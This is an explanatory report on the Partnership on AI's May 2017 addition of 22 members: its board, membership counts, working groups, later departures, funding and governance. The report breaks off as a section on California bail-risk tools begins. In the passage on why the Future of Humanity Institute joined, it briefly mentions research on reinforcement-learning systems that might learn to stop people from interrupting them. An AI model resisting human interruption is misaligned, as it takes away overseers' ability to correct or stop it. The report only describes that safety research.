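# The Partnership on AI's May 2017 expansion to civil-society groups and new companies

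## What the Partnership on AI was before May 2017

On 16 May 2017 the Partnership on AI (PAI), a non-profit that large technology companies had set up to study and recommend good practice in artificial intelligence, announced 22 new member organisations. Eight were companies and fourteen were non-profits, including Human Rights Watch, UNICEF and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. The expansion brought some regular critics of the technology industry into a body that the industry had designed and was paying for, but it left open how much say they would have.

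In May 2017, the Partnership on AI (PAI) was nearly eight months old. Its founders had already decided who would sit on its board and where its initial funding would come from, and the new members joined under those arrangements.

### The launch in September 2016

Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, Google and Google's London AI laboratory, DeepMind, announced the Partnership on AI (PAI) on 28 September 2016 at IBM's Watson headquarters in New York. Its full name was the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society. According to its first website (Partnership on AI, 2016), the idea came from informal talks earlier that year among scientists at the five companies (Google and DeepMind counted as one), who had been discussing the social effects of their work at workshops and conferences.

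The companies chose researchers to represent them. Ralf Herbrich ran machine learning at Amazon, Yann LeCun directed AI research at Facebook, and Francesca Rossi was an IBM research scientist interested in AI ethics. The interim co-chairs were Eric Horvitz, who directed Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and its head of applied AI.

PAI started with three goals. It would support research and recommend best practices on subjects from fairness and privacy to the reliability of AI systems. It would also give AI researchers and other interested parties a regular place to talk, and help the public understand the technology. By April 2017, when *Partnership on AI* (Horvitz and Suleyman, 2017) invited organisations to join, PAI had a fourth goal, which was to find and support AI projects with a social purpose.

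The founders talked a good deal about accountability at the launch. Suleyman (2016), in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, wrote of a need for "new models of open collaboration and accountability". The founders also adopted eight "tenets", one of which was that AI research should be accountable to a broad range of stakeholders, while another committed them to opposing AI that would violate human rights or international conventions. But best practices are voluntary, and the founders did not mention any penalty in the press release or on the website for a company that ignored them.

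The companies had their own reasons to want such a body. Horvitz and Ethan Fast, a doctoral student at Stanford, had just analysed thirty years of *New York Times* articles about AI. According to Xconomy's *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*, they found that discussion had risen sharply since 2009 and had stayed more optimistic than pessimistic, while worries about jobs, ethics and loss of control had grown. Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, judged that PAI aimed at least partly to defuse such worries. In a statement for the launch, Herbrich named customer trust as one of the things PAI would improve, which gives that reading some support, though a company that wants to calm the public can also want better practice.

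### What the founders promised

The launch press release, reprinted in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016), contains four commitments specific enough to compare with what came later.

The founders promised that the board would have "equal representation of corporate and non-corporate members". Parloff reported a plan for ten seats, five of them for the companies. This is the firmest of the four promises because anyone can check it by counting. It is also narrow, because the founders did not specify who would choose the non-corporate members, and a computer-science professor, a foundation officer and a civil-rights campaigner would all count equally.

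The founding companies would each contribute money and research resources, but they gave no figure. Xconomy wrote of an undisclosed sum over multiple years, and the amount was still undisclosed four months later, according to Nextgov's *A Massive AI Partnership Is Tapping Civil Rights and Economic Experts* (2017). The founders named no other source of funds in the release, so PAI initially depended on the companies for which it meant to write guidance.

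The founders planned to share leadership with "independent third-parties". Horvitz went further, describing a "fiercely independent" organisation to Xconomy. The founders did not define independence, but they counted academics, user advocates and "industry domain experts" as independent. Someone working in industry could therefore apparently qualify, provided their employer was not one of the founders.

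PAI did "not intend to lobby government or other policymaking bodies", but this statement did not ban it from lobbying. The companies behind PAI also remained free to lobby for themselves.

On the website, the founders also promised to make PAI's actions public, including "much of its discussions, meetings, results, and guidance". The word "much" gave them wide discretion over what to keep private.

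### Apple and the first board

Apple was notably absent from PAI's launch in September 2016, but joined as a founding member on 27 January 2017. Apple had been collaborating with PAI since before the September announcement, according to a PAI statement reprinted in MacDailyNews' *Apple joins Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft in Artificial Intelligence research group*. SiliconANGLE's *Apple joins ethical AI research group as founding member* (2017) reported that founding status required Apple to contribute money and research and allowed it to appoint an employee to the board. Apple appointed Tom Gruber, who led advanced development for its voice assistant, Siri. In a statement quoted in Vanian's *Apple Is Now a Member of a Big Artificial Intelligence Group* (2017), Gruber said Apple was taking an active part because this would benefit the company, its customers and the industry.

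PAI's board grew from ten members to twelve because adding a sixth company seat required adding a sixth independent one. PAI named all twelve on the day Apple joined. It called them trustees at first and directors later.

| Company directors | Independent directors |
|---|---|
| Greg Corrado, Google/DeepMind | Dario Amodei, research scientist at OpenAI |
| Tom Gruber, Apple | Subbarao Kambhampati, professor at Arizona State University and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) |
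| Ralf Herbrich, Amazon | Deirdre Mulligan, associate professor at the University of California, Berkeley |
| Eric Horvitz, Microsoft | Carol Rose, executive director of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts |
| Yann LeCun, Facebook | Eric Sears, senior program officer at the MacArthur Foundation |
| Francesca Rossi, IBM | Jason Furman, senior fellow at the Peterson Institute for International Economics |

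All twelve had equal voting rights. Under a simple majority rule, neither side could pass a motion without at least one vote from the other, so the independents could block the companies if they voted together.

It is less clear how the independent members were chosen. Horvitz said in an article carried by Nextgov that the board had selected them for their expertise in civil rights, economics and open research. The only board members PAI had named before that week were the companies' representatives, so the companies appear to have chosen the people who were meant to balance them. There is nothing sinister in this, since someone has to appoint a new non-profit's first board, but it makes the equal numbers of company and independent members weaker evidence of independence than they seem.

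The independent directors came from varied backgrounds. Only Rose came from a campaigning rights organisation. Kambhampati headed the field's main scientific society, which the founders had named at the launch as a likely participant. Amodei worked for OpenAI, then a non-profit AI laboratory. Ravipati noted in *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board* that OpenAI's supporters included Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Microsoft was a founding company of the Partnership, and Amazon Web Services was part of another, Amazon. An "independent" director was not employed by a founding company but could still have ties to the industry.

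Several of the independent directors said publicly what they wanted from their seats. Sears (2017), in *Understanding the Public Interest Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that research and policy would probably neglect problems such as machine bias unless philanthropy helped. Furman, who had chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, wanted more AI in the American economy and thought it would come only if people felt comfortable with it. Rose wanted the people who build AI systems to think about civil liberties as they work, and told a reporter that she would leave if PAI turned out to be toothless. Apart from voting, resigning publicly was about the only sanction an independent director had.

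### Directors and Partners

A director is a person with a vote on the board. A Partner is an organisation that belongs to PAI, which does not by itself give it a board seat. Organisations apply to become Partners, and the board must approve each application, according to PAI's governance page.

Each founding company was a Partner and had a director who served on its behalf. In *PAI Announces New Institutional Board Directors*, from November 2018, the Partnership on AI announced new representatives for Apple and Facebook and thanked Gruber and LeCun for their service. The independent directors had looser ties to their institutions, a difference some of the press missed. Nonprofit Quarterly (2017) reported that six non-profits had joined alongside Apple in January, and counted Berkeley, the MacArthur Foundation and the Peterson Institute among them. According to the headline on Ravipati's article,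 two universities were joining the board.

Six individuals had joined, but Nextgov reported that week that their organisations were "not officially affiliated yet". When the Partnership on AI announced its expansion in May, it listed only three of those organisations, AAAI, the ACLU and OpenAI, as existing non-profit Partners. Mulligan, Sears and Furman therefore had votes although their institutions were not Partners. The groups that joined in May became Partners without having a director of their own.

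PAI had given two different accounts of what Partners could decide. In the spring of 2017, Horvitz and Suleyman told prospective members that the Partners would determine PAI's activities. In its January statement, however, PAI had assigned direction and oversight to the board. An Executive Steering Committee would commission and evaluate work within the scope the board set, and an executive director appointed by the board would run the organisation day to day.

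### The Thematic Pillars

PAI arranged its planned work under seven headings, which it called Thematic Pillars. Data & Society, a research institute that joined in May, listed all seven in its own announcement. The Partnership on AI later described the first six on its website in roughly these terms:

- Safety-Critical AI: studies and best practices for AI in fields such as healthcare and transport, where mistakes can kill.
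- Fair, Transparent and Accountable AI: ways to detect and correct bias in data and in the systems that developers build from it, and systems that can explain their inferences.
- Collaborations Between People and AI Systems: tools that help a doctor reach a diagnosis or a driver avoid a crash, and ways for such tools to convey how confident they are.
- AI, Labor and the Economy: the effects of automation on jobs, and how to share the gains widely without stifling competition.
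- Social and Societal Influences of AI: effects on privacy, democracy, criminal justice and human rights, including the risk that recommendation systems manipulate opinion.
- AI and Social Good: projects in areas such as education, housing, public health and sustainability, some of them "moonshots".
- Special Initiatives: apparently a heading for whatever did not fit elsewhere. Lyons (2018), in *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons*, told a congressional subcommittee that PAI would also support projects beyond the named pillars if they matched its tenets.

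Little in the Partnership's pillars was contentious. Romano (2017) noted in *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course* that several of them were close to the principles that AI researchers had agreed on at a conference in Asilomar, California, earlier that year.

PAI committed to more under some pillars than others. Under safety and fairness, it planned to develop best practices. Under social and societal influences, the pillar closest to the daily work of a group like Human Rights Watch, it offered "thoughtful collaboration and open dialogue". Lyons testified that by April 2018 PAI had set up its first working groups, on labour, safety and fairness, but not yet one for the social pillar. The fairness group could still take up some rights questions, such as biased tools in criminal justice.

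### What was missing in the spring of 2017

The board was split evenly between six company and six non-company directors, but the membership consisted of the six founding companies and only three non-profit Partners. Of those three, AAAI was a scientific society and OpenAI an AI laboratory, so the ACLU was the only civil-society group in the ordinary sense. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research non-profit, had not yet joined, although the founders had said at the launch that they were in discussions with it.

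The Partnership on AI (PAI) was still looking for an executive director when it announced the 22 new Partners in May 2017. The founders had planned for one since September 2016, and Nextgov expected an appointment soon after the board's first meeting, in San Francisco on 3 February 2017. The directors met again that spring, at a two-day retreat in Chicago, and chose a first set of initiatives, including working groups. PAI named Terah Lyons, a former White House technology adviser, as executive director in October.

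## Who joined in May 2017 and how the membership changed

With the May 2017 announcement, PAI grew from 10 Partners to 32, and non-profits became the majority, with 17 of the 32. That majority depended on counting OpenAI as a non-profit. Only about six of the 17 were rights or privacy groups.

### The 22 new Partners

The table keeps the Partnership on AI's division between companies and non-profits, but splits the non-profits further because they include groups as different as a human-rights campaign and an AI laboratory.

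| Kind | Organisation | What it was in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Cogitai | American AI start-up |
| | eBay | Online marketplace |
| | Intel | Chipmaker |
| | McKinsey & Company | Management consultancy |
| | Salesforce | Business-software company |
| | SAP | German business-software company |
| | Sony | Japanese electronics and entertainment company |
| | Zalando | German online fashion retailer |
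| Rights and privacy advocates | Center for Democracy & Technology | Washington group working on digital rights |
| | Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) | Digital civil-liberties group |
| | Future of Privacy Forum | Washington think tank on data privacy |
| | Human Rights Watch | Group that investigates human-rights abuses worldwide |
| | Upturn | Washington group working on technology and civil rights |
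| Research institutes | Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence | AI laboratory in Seattle |
| | Centre for Internet and Society | Indian institute for internet policy |
| | Data & Society Research Institute | New York institute for the social effects of data technology |
| | Digital Asia Hub | Hong Kong centre for the study of technology in Asia |
| | Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | Oxford institute for large-scale risks to humanity |
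| | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Cambridge centre for the long-term impact of AI |
| UN bodies and others | UNICEF | The UN's agency for children |
| | AI Forum of New Zealand | National association for the AI sector |
| | XPRIZE Foundation | Organiser of prize competitions for new technology |

The eight companies included businesses well outside the small circle that led AI research, such as a fashion retailer and a consultancy. A year earlier, Sony had announced an investment in Cogitai, another of the eight, and plans for the two to develop AI together (Sony, 2016). McKinsey already had a tie to PAI because James Manyika, one of its senior partners, had attended the board's Chicago retreat as an outside guest. The other guests were Julia Angwin, an investigative journalist, and Sendhil Mullainathan, a Harvard economist.

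Some of the non-profits are hard to classify. Axios' *Google, Facebook's AI group adds new members* (2017) describes Upturn as a "Washington-based consultancy" with a record of work on big data and civil rights. The Centre for Internet and Society does both advocacy and research. Smith's *Partnership on AI Welcomes New Members, Including 14 Nonprofits* says that most of the additions were advocacy groups and non-governmental organisations, which is true only if research institutes count as non-governmental organisations. Five of the 22 additions were advocacy groups in the narrower sense.

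A non-profit is not necessarily independent of industry, since it can take corporate money or have companies as members. PAI did not say who funded the fourteen non-profits that joined, and the Future of Privacy Forum did not name its funders when it announced that it was joining. A sector association such as the AI Forum of New Zealand also has a different relationship to AI companies from a group that campaigns against their practices. Other newcomers had already worked with PAI's founders. UNICEF, for example, ran a platform called Magic Box on which IBM, Google and others pooled data for use in emergencies.

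The expansion made PAI more international. Its first ten Partners were all American except DeepMind. The 22 new members included organisations from Germany, Japan, India, Hong Kong and New Zealand. Malavika Jayaram, who represented Digital Asia Hub, worked on how AI's effects might differ in Asia.

PAI introduced seven representatives by name, including Jayaram. Four of the others came from companies: Hiroaki Kitano from Sony, Richard Socher from Salesforce, Yinyin Liu from Intel and Markus Noga from SAP. The remaining two were Chris Fabian of UNICEF and Stephen Cave of the Leverhulme Centre. PAI introduced nobody from the five advocacy groups, although they gave the announcement much of its interest. Axios thought their arrival showed that AI was heading for a collision with questions of privacy and discrimination.

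### Why they joined

The organisations that explained their decision mostly described work they were already doing and hoped to extend.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) joined PAI and chose to focus on its safety-critical pillar. FHI had already written papers with DeepMind, one of PAI's founders, on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Such a system might learn to prevent people from interrupting it if interruptions reduced its reward, and the papers set out ways to avoid this. Nick Bostrom, FHI's director, welcomed the chance to expand "our industry and nonprofit collaborations on AI safety". Achim Steiner, director of the Oxford Martin School, which had helped to establish FHI, argued in the school's *FHI joins leading tech firms in AI safety mission* (2017) that safety and ethics deserved as much weight as technical progress.

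Data & Society thought that "utopian dreaming and dystopian anxiety" dominated discussion of AI, and that research into how people actually encounter the technology could bring some clarity. It hoped this research would suggest directions for policy and design as well as engineering.

PAI invited the Future of Privacy Forum to join, according to the Forum's *FPF Joins Leading Civil Society Groups, Academics and Companies*, so at least one newcomer was invited rather than applying unprompted. The Forum wanted to learn how good privacy practices could apply to AI and whether AI would require new privacy standards. Its senior counsel, Brenda Leong, offered the Forum's expertise to support "responsible implementation" of AI.

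EFF's interests were closer to those of a watchdog. The Partnership on AI's short profile of the group, *Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF)*, lists its concerns as privacy, free speech and protection from unjust automated decisions. EFF also wanted AI systems that users could inspect and control. A campaigning group and a company that sells AI could easily disagree on these aims.

Romano wondered at the time how much influence such groups would have over PAI's positions when those positions conflicted with its corporate members' business interests. A majority of the membership would not guarantee them influence, because the newcomers had no seats on the board.

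### Counting the members

When the Partnership on AI announced another 21 Partners in October 2017, it said it already had 32. That number is correct only if Google and DeepMind are counted separately. Counted this way, the membership changed as follows.

| Date | Companies | Non-profits | Total | Non-profit share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 16 May 2017 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 30% |
| After 16 May 2017 | 15 | 17 | 32 | 53% |
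| After October 2017 | 19 | 34 | 53 | 64% |

The non-company majority in May depended on how OpenAI is classified. OpenAI built AI, as the founding companies did, and counting it as a company makes the May total 16 to 16.

PAI itself has moved OpenAI back and forth between membership categories. Partnership on AI's *PAI 2019 Annual Report* (2020) lists OpenAI among the for-profit Partners, and a year later PAI again listed it under industry. Partnership on AI's *Meeting the Moment* (2024), its annual report for 2023, lists OpenAI under "civil society", a term that ordinarily refers to groups such as the ACLU, not to one of the world's leading AI developers. The same heading includes the MetLife Foundation and the foundation of BSA, a software trade group.

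The 21 members added in October shifted the balance further from companies, but mainly towards universities. Four were companies: Accenture, Affectiva, Element AI and the chipmaker NVIDIA. PAI placed the other 17 in the "nonprofit and academic sectors", and at least eight were university departments or centres. One was the Tech Policy Lab (2017) at the University of Washington, which welcomed the prospect of open dialogue with industry and hoped to make technology policy wiser and more inclusive.

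Rights and privacy groups alone made up a much smaller share. Before May, the ACLU was the only one among the ten Partners. Five more joined in May, making six of 32, or 19%. Amnesty International and Article 19, a free-expression group, joined in October, making eight of 53, or 15%. The advocates' share fell in October even as the non-profit share rose. A looser definition would add the Centre for Internet and Society in May, and the AI Now Institute and the British think tank Doteveryone in October, for a share of 22% after May and 21% after October.

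The number of companies in the Partnership on AI (PAI) barely changed between October 2017, when there were 19, and 2023. PAI counted 98 Partners in February 2021, 17 of them in industry. The total fell to 95 in PAI's *Creating Impact Through Community* (2021), then rose to 119 in the report for 2023, with 19 in industry. By PAI's own labels, all of the net growth since October 2017 had come from outside industry. *Our Partners*, PAI's current membership page, gives a total of 142.

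### What became of the four initiatives

PAI announced four initiatives alongside the new members. It ran the working groups much as planned and sponsored a best-paper award. A broader programme replaced the Civil Society Fellowship, and the AI Grand Challenges series seems never to have started.

The working groups mattered most because they let Partners shape the content of PAI's guidance. Partnership on AI's *"AI, Labor, and the Economy" Working Group launches in New York City* describes them as the main way to bring technologists, academics and civil society together. Members could commission research and suggest best practices. The labour group started in April 2018 and drew on more than 25 organisations. Groups on fairness and on safety followed in May, and by August the three groups involved more than 150 people.

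PAI gave each group one co-chair from a company and one from outside industry, as Partnership on AI's *Working Group Charters* shows:

| Working group | Co-chair from a company | Co-chair from outside industry |
|---|---|---|
| AI, Labor, and the Economy | Michael Chui, McKinsey | Elonnai Hickok, Centre for Internet and Society |
| Safety-Critical AI | Ashish Kapoor, Microsoft | Peter Eckersley, EFF |
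| Fair, Transparent and Accountable AI | Verity Harding, DeepMind | Edward Felten, Princeton |

Half of the six co-chairs came from organisations that had joined in May 2017. This is the best evidence that the expansion gave newcomers real work to do, and it partly answers Romano's question. A co-chair could influence a group's agenda and drafts, though the board still set the scope of PAI's work. Eckersley, a former EFF technologist, soon took a more central role at PAI, which announced him as its director of research in September 2018.

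The planned Civil Society Fellowship was meant to help people at non-profits who wanted to collaborate on questions about AI and society. Partnership on AI's *Call for Applications* (2019) opened a wider programme, inviting researchers from any discipline, at member organisations or elsewhere, to spend between six months and two years at PAI's San Francisco office. PAI still offered financial support to fellows from civil-society, advocacy and academic institutions. Five researchers took part in 2019. But a fellowship for researchers in San Francisco is less useful to a small advocacy group than help for its existing staff, particularly if the group is in Bangalore or Hong Kong.

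PAI had described the best-paper award as "cross-conference", and it later sponsored awards at the conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), created by the scientific societies AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery. According to ACM SIGAI's *AI Matters, Volume 4, Issue 3* (2018), the first AIES took place in New Orleans in February 2018 and attracted 162 submissions. Both societies were PAI Partners by then.

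One of the winning papers, *An AI Race: Rhetoric and Risks*, warned about describing AI development as a race for strategic advantage. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, its authors were that centre's executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Stephen Cave, who had represented the Leverhulme Centre when it joined PAI. In 2019 AIES gave the PAI-sponsored prize for best student paper to Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, who had studied what happens when auditors publicly name biased commercial AI products. So PAI's sponsorship did not prevent a prize from going to work that could embarrass technology companies. Raji was also one of PAI's first fellows.

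The AI Grand Challenges were supposed to encourage ambitious uses of AI against long-term social problems. PAI's annual reports for 2019 and 2020 describe no such series of challenges. The closest match in them is the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest to build software that identifies manipulated video. PAI advised on the contest through a steering committee and later published six recommendations drawn from it. This work was useful, but it addressed a much narrower problem than the announcement had suggested.

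### Which of the 22 remain

Thirteen of the 22 organizations that joined in May 2017 are listed as Partners in the Partnership on AI (PAI)'s 2025 annual report, published in 2026. They are eleven of the fourteen non-profits and two of the eight companies, Intel and Sony. PAI's earlier lists narrow down when the other nine left.

| Missing from PAI's list by | Organisations |
|---|---|
| January 2020 | Human Rights Watch, eBay, SAP, Zalando |
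| February 2021 | Salesforce, Cogitai |
| Early 2024 | EFF, FHI |
| Early 2026 | McKinsey |

PAI gave no reasons in these reports for any of the departures. Human Rights Watch and EFF may have left in protest, or because their staff or priorities changed. FHI was winding down before it closed in April 2024, so its absence is not good evidence that it had rejected the industry.

The timing also shows that EFF did not leave in protest with Access Now, another digital-rights group, which resigned publicly in October 2020. VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020) still described EFF as a member, and PAI listed it again the following February. EFF may have come to share Access Now's doubts later.

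Six of the eight companies have left, compared with two of the five advocates. This is evidence against a general exodus of critics, although the numbers are small and the two advocates that left were among the best known. Some organizations also continue to work with PAI after leaving the list. Salesforce is not on the 2025 list, but the same report quotes Paula Goldman, Salesforce's chief ethical and humane use officer, on "our collaboration within the Enterprise AI Steering Committee", a PAI group on how businesses use AI.

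## Who held the board seats and paid the bills

The organisations that joined in May 2017 could work on PAI's projects, but they had no vote on its board. The founding companies, whose grants had helped start PAI, kept half of the seats.

### The equal-seats rule

The Partnership on AI's bylaws require as many directors from non-profits as from companies, according to its web page *Transparency and Governance*. The rule applies only to the board, so PAI could admit any number of non-profits as members without adding a director from outside industry.

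Each founding company kept its seat, with Google and DeepMind taking turns in the one they shared. The companies' directors had term limits, as the Partnership on AI noted in 2018, but the limits applied to the directors, not the companies. When Horvitz's term ended in 2024, the Partnership appointed another Microsoft employee, Natasha Crampton. In August 2025, it replaced the directors from Google DeepMind and IBM with their colleagues. It is unclear whether IBM's new director, Roslyn Docktor, stayed, because the Partnership's *Annual Report 2025* names the other two directors appointed that month but not her.

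The May 2017 expansion did not change the balance on the board. PAI's tax filing for that year, summarised in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, lists six directors from the founding companies and six others. The six others are the same people who had joined the board by January, and none came from the 22 new Partners. The list does not exactly match the 2017 board, since it includes two company directors whom PAI announced only in November 2018.

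The balance may have tipped towards the companies afterwards. The filing for 2018 lists six company directors and three others (Furman, Rose and Sears). The lists in these filings have gaps, since Rose is missing in 2019 but appears again in 2020, and PAI said in November 2018 that the two sides were equal. But Partnership on AI's *Meet the Team*, from about 2021, also shows the companies ahead, by six seats to five, unless PAI's own chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, counted as the sixth non-profit director. Even if the seats were divided equally, the non-profit side would have had less influence if some of its seats were empty.

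PAI enlarged the board in 2023 and 2024. Partnership on AI's *Our Team*, a list from before the August 2025 changes, includes 18 directors. Nine came from non-profits and nine from companies, if the BBC counts as a non-profit and OpenAI as a company. If OpenAI counted as civil society, as in PAI's report for 2023, non-profits would have had ten directors and companies eight.

The founding companies' share of the board had fallen from half to a third. The other three company seats belonged to people from OpenAI, Capital One and Intel. Of the 22 organisations that joined in May 2017, only Intel appears on any of these lists with an employee as a director. The Partnership on AI (2023) announced that director, Lama Nachman of Intel Labs, in October 2023, more than six years after Intel joined. None of the five advocacy groups that joined in May 2017 appears on any of the lists.

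Employees of founding companies chaired the Partnership on AI's board for most of its history. Horvitz of Microsoft handed over to Jerremy Holland of Apple in 2023. In March 2026 the Partnership appointed Jatin Aythora, who runs research and development at the BBC, as chair.

### Who chooses the directors

Form 990, the yearly tax return for American non-profits, requires PAI to state whether it has members in the legal sense, whether anyone other than the board can appoint directors, and whether anyone else must approve the board's decisions. It must explain each "yes" in writing. Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 contains no such explanations, which implies that PAI answered "no" to all three. If so, Partners cannot elect directors or overrule them, and the board fills its own vacancies.

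This is hard to reconcile with the founding companies' seats. SiliconANGLE reported in 2017 that founding status allowed Apple to appoint an employee to the board. If the companies still had that right in 2024, PAI should have explained it in the filing. Perhaps the companies suggest a name and the board elects that person, or the formal right has lapsed.

PAI also reported that 17 of its 19 voting directors in 2024 were "independent". The nineteenth was probably Finlay, which would explain the odd number. On this form, independence mostly depends on whether a director takes pay from the organisation or does business with it, so an Amazon employee can qualify. Nine of the directors were company employees, so at least seven of the 17 must have worked for companies.

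PAI's conflict-of-interest policy requires directors to disclose any financial interest in a transaction the board is considering. That would cover a contract with a director's firm, but less obviously a company's interest in keeping guidance about its own products mild.

### What the directors could decide

The board had to approve every new Partner and neither side had a majority on it, so the companies could have kept out a critic by voting together. They let in the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch, which is good evidence that they were not rejecting all critics, although PAI's announcements name only the successful applicants.

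Directors of the Partnership on AI (PAI) approve its overall research and strategy but do not decide the content or conclusions of individual projects. PAI says this stops directors from dictating findings, even when those findings conflict with the founding companies' profit interests.

I think this rule was the newcomers' best protection, at least on paper. A director from Facebook had no formal right to strike a paragraph from a report on biased algorithms, and Rose had no formal right to insert one. Lyons similarly told VentureBeat in 2019 that companies could not veto work just because it made them look bad. Neither the page that sets out the rule nor an earlier version of the page is dated, however, so PAI may have adopted the rule after 2017.

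The rule left decisions about content with PAI itself. Partners could contribute to a project but, in PAI's phrase, "never individually dictate". An advocacy group that wanted a stronger recommendation had to persuade PAI's staff and the rest of its working group. The board could still influence a project indirectly by approving the research programme and appointing the executive director.

### Where the money came from

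PAI receives multi-year grants from its founding companies and an annual charitable contribution from every company that joins as a Partner. PAI's governance page mentions no such payment for non-profits.

Foundations also funded PAI. The MacArthur Foundation's *Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society* lists a two-year, $1 million grant in 2017 and a total of about $3.3 million by 2025, nearly all of it for general operations. Sears, a MacArthur officer, was vice chair of PAI's board until 2023. The Ford Foundation, another funder, has had an employee on the board since 2024. Some of the directors who balanced the companies therefore also came from donors.

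PAI's filings give its finances from 2017 onwards, in millions of dollars:

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.5 | 0.8 | 6.6 |
| 2018 | 10.2 | 3.0 | 13.9 |
| 2019 | 6.1 | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| 2020 | 7.7 | 8.5 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 9.6 |
| 2022 | 6.6 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| 2023 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 6.6 |
| 2024 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 |

Nearly all of the Partnership on AI's (PAI) revenue came from contributions, with some rent in later years. ProPublica's summary does not separate company money from foundation money. PAI reported that 53% of its 2025 revenue was corporate and 47% philanthropic, but those figures can't be used to estimate the split in 2017, when it had only just started raising money.

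### Does untied money make PAI independent?

The Partnership on AI (PAI) treats company contributions as general operating support, meaning money for the organisation as a whole and not for a particular project. The companies get no goods or services in return. PAI argues in *Our Funding* that this "ensures our independence as an organization and in all areas of our work".

The argument is right about one kind of influence. A company that pays for a study of facial recognition can try to negotiate what the study covers, but it loses that chance if its money goes into a shared fund. Foundations, by contrast, can fund specific PAI projects with agreed outputs.

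A donor to the shared fund can still decline to renew. Staff who know that a contribution comes up for renewal every year may soften a report without any threat or request from the donor. Leaving the money unrestricted does not reduce this pressure, but having many donors, long grants or savings does.

At the end of 2018, PAI's net assets would have covered more than four years of spending at that year's rate, though some of that sum may have been grants promised but not yet paid. PAI spent more than it received in each of the next five years, by $7.3 million in total. By the end of 2023 it had enough for about ten months, so losing a large donor would have hurt it much more than in 2018.

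PAI also relied heavily on large donors. In its 2024 filing, it reported on donors who had each given more than 2% of its total support over the previous five years, or about $700,000. Their giving above that threshold came to $15.0 million, or 45% of all contributions. Their full share was higher, because the calculation leaves out the first $700,000 from each. The filing does not name them, and they may not all be companies. MacArthur, which made grants worth $1.55 million in 2020 and 2022, was presumably one.

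Baidu, the Chinese search company, joined PAI in 2018 as its only Chinese member and left in 2020. It blamed high membership fees and its own financial troubles, according to the news item *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI*, which also cites an estimate by *Wired* that companies paid a few hundred thousand dollars. That was tiny compared with Baidu's 2019 revenue of $15.4 billion, and experts suspected that tension between the United States and China was the real reason. IndiaAI, an Indian government website, quoted a statement from Baidu saying it was discussing renewal.

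I would not read Baidu's exit as pressure on PAI, since nothing suggests that Baidu objected to PAI's work, but it does help show what losing a company would cost. A fee of $300,000 would have been about 4% of PAI's 2020 revenue, which was up by a quarter from the previous year, so PAI could afford to lose an ordinary company Partner. Losing several founding companies at once would have been harder to absorb, particularly if they gave more than the usual fee.

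Philanthropy provided 47% of PAI's revenue in 2025, so PAI would have kept nearly half its income even if every company had stopped paying. It has continued to raise philanthropic money, and in May it announced $500,000 from the fund Humanity AI (Partnership on AI, 2026).

### Staff and time

Large companies could send researchers and policy staff on full salaries to PAI meetings. Small advocacy groups had to take people away from court cases or campaigns to attend, and a seat in a working group was of little use to a group that could not spare anyone.

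Lyons told VentureBeat in 2019 that PAI could not expect civil-society groups to turn up without "appropriate compensation and financial support", because they had too few resources. PAI therefore paid for their participation as part of what it called "capacity building", which Lyons hoped would start to level the playing field.

The Partnership on AI (PAI) seems to have paid participants only small sums. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 lists grants of $127,500 in 2019 and $222,869 in 2020, or 2 to 3% of its spending, and some of that grant money may have gone to other things. PAI reported no grants in 2024, although it could have paid participants in other ways, such as through fees or travel costs.

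Even generous payments would have closed only part of the gap between advocates and the companies. Payments can let an advocate attend meetings, but the companies also know how their own systems work and can decide whether to adopt the group's recommendations.

### The SAIGE Council

In October 2025 the Partnership on AI launched the SAIGE Council, a standing group of outside experts. Finlay called it "fundamental" to her commitment to keeping PAI's guidance independent and high-quality. Seven of its thirteen initial members worked at universities, including the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson. Others came from non-profits such as Data Privacy Brasil.

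The council has considerable expertise but, as far as PAI has described it, no power to make decisions. According to Partnership on AI's *SAIGE Council*, the council advises on PAI's strategic plan, identifies research needs and recommends actions. PAI mentions no right to block a publication, appoint a director or publish a dissent. Finlay, who runs PAI, also chairs the council, which is supposed to advise PAI independently.

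The council also has fairly close ties to industry. Its first members included employees of Microsoft and OpenAI. The OpenAI employee was Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had earlier sat on PAI's board for Facebook and has since left OpenAI. Microsoft also provided the money for a fund to set up the council, as the Partnership on AI (2024) had announced the previous December. Because that gift was for a specific purpose, it is an exception to PAI's practice of taking company money only as general support. PAI's governance page does not rule this out, since it promises only that "primary corporate funding" will not be tied to specific purposes.

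## How the Partnership's independence was questioned and tested

PAI took few public positions for almost two years after the May 2017 expansion, so there was little evidence to answer Romano's question of how much influence rights groups would have when their views conflicted with member companies' business. PAI released its first research report in April 2019, according to VentureBeat.

Two disputes then partly answered the question of PAI's independence, one over software for courts, which none of its big companies sold, and the other over facial recognition, which several of them did.

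### The dispute over California's bail law

A pretrial risk assessment tool estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. Developers build the tool by looking for patterns in the records of past defendants. It turns details such as a new defendant's age and criminal history into a score, which judges can use when deciding whether to keep the person in jail.

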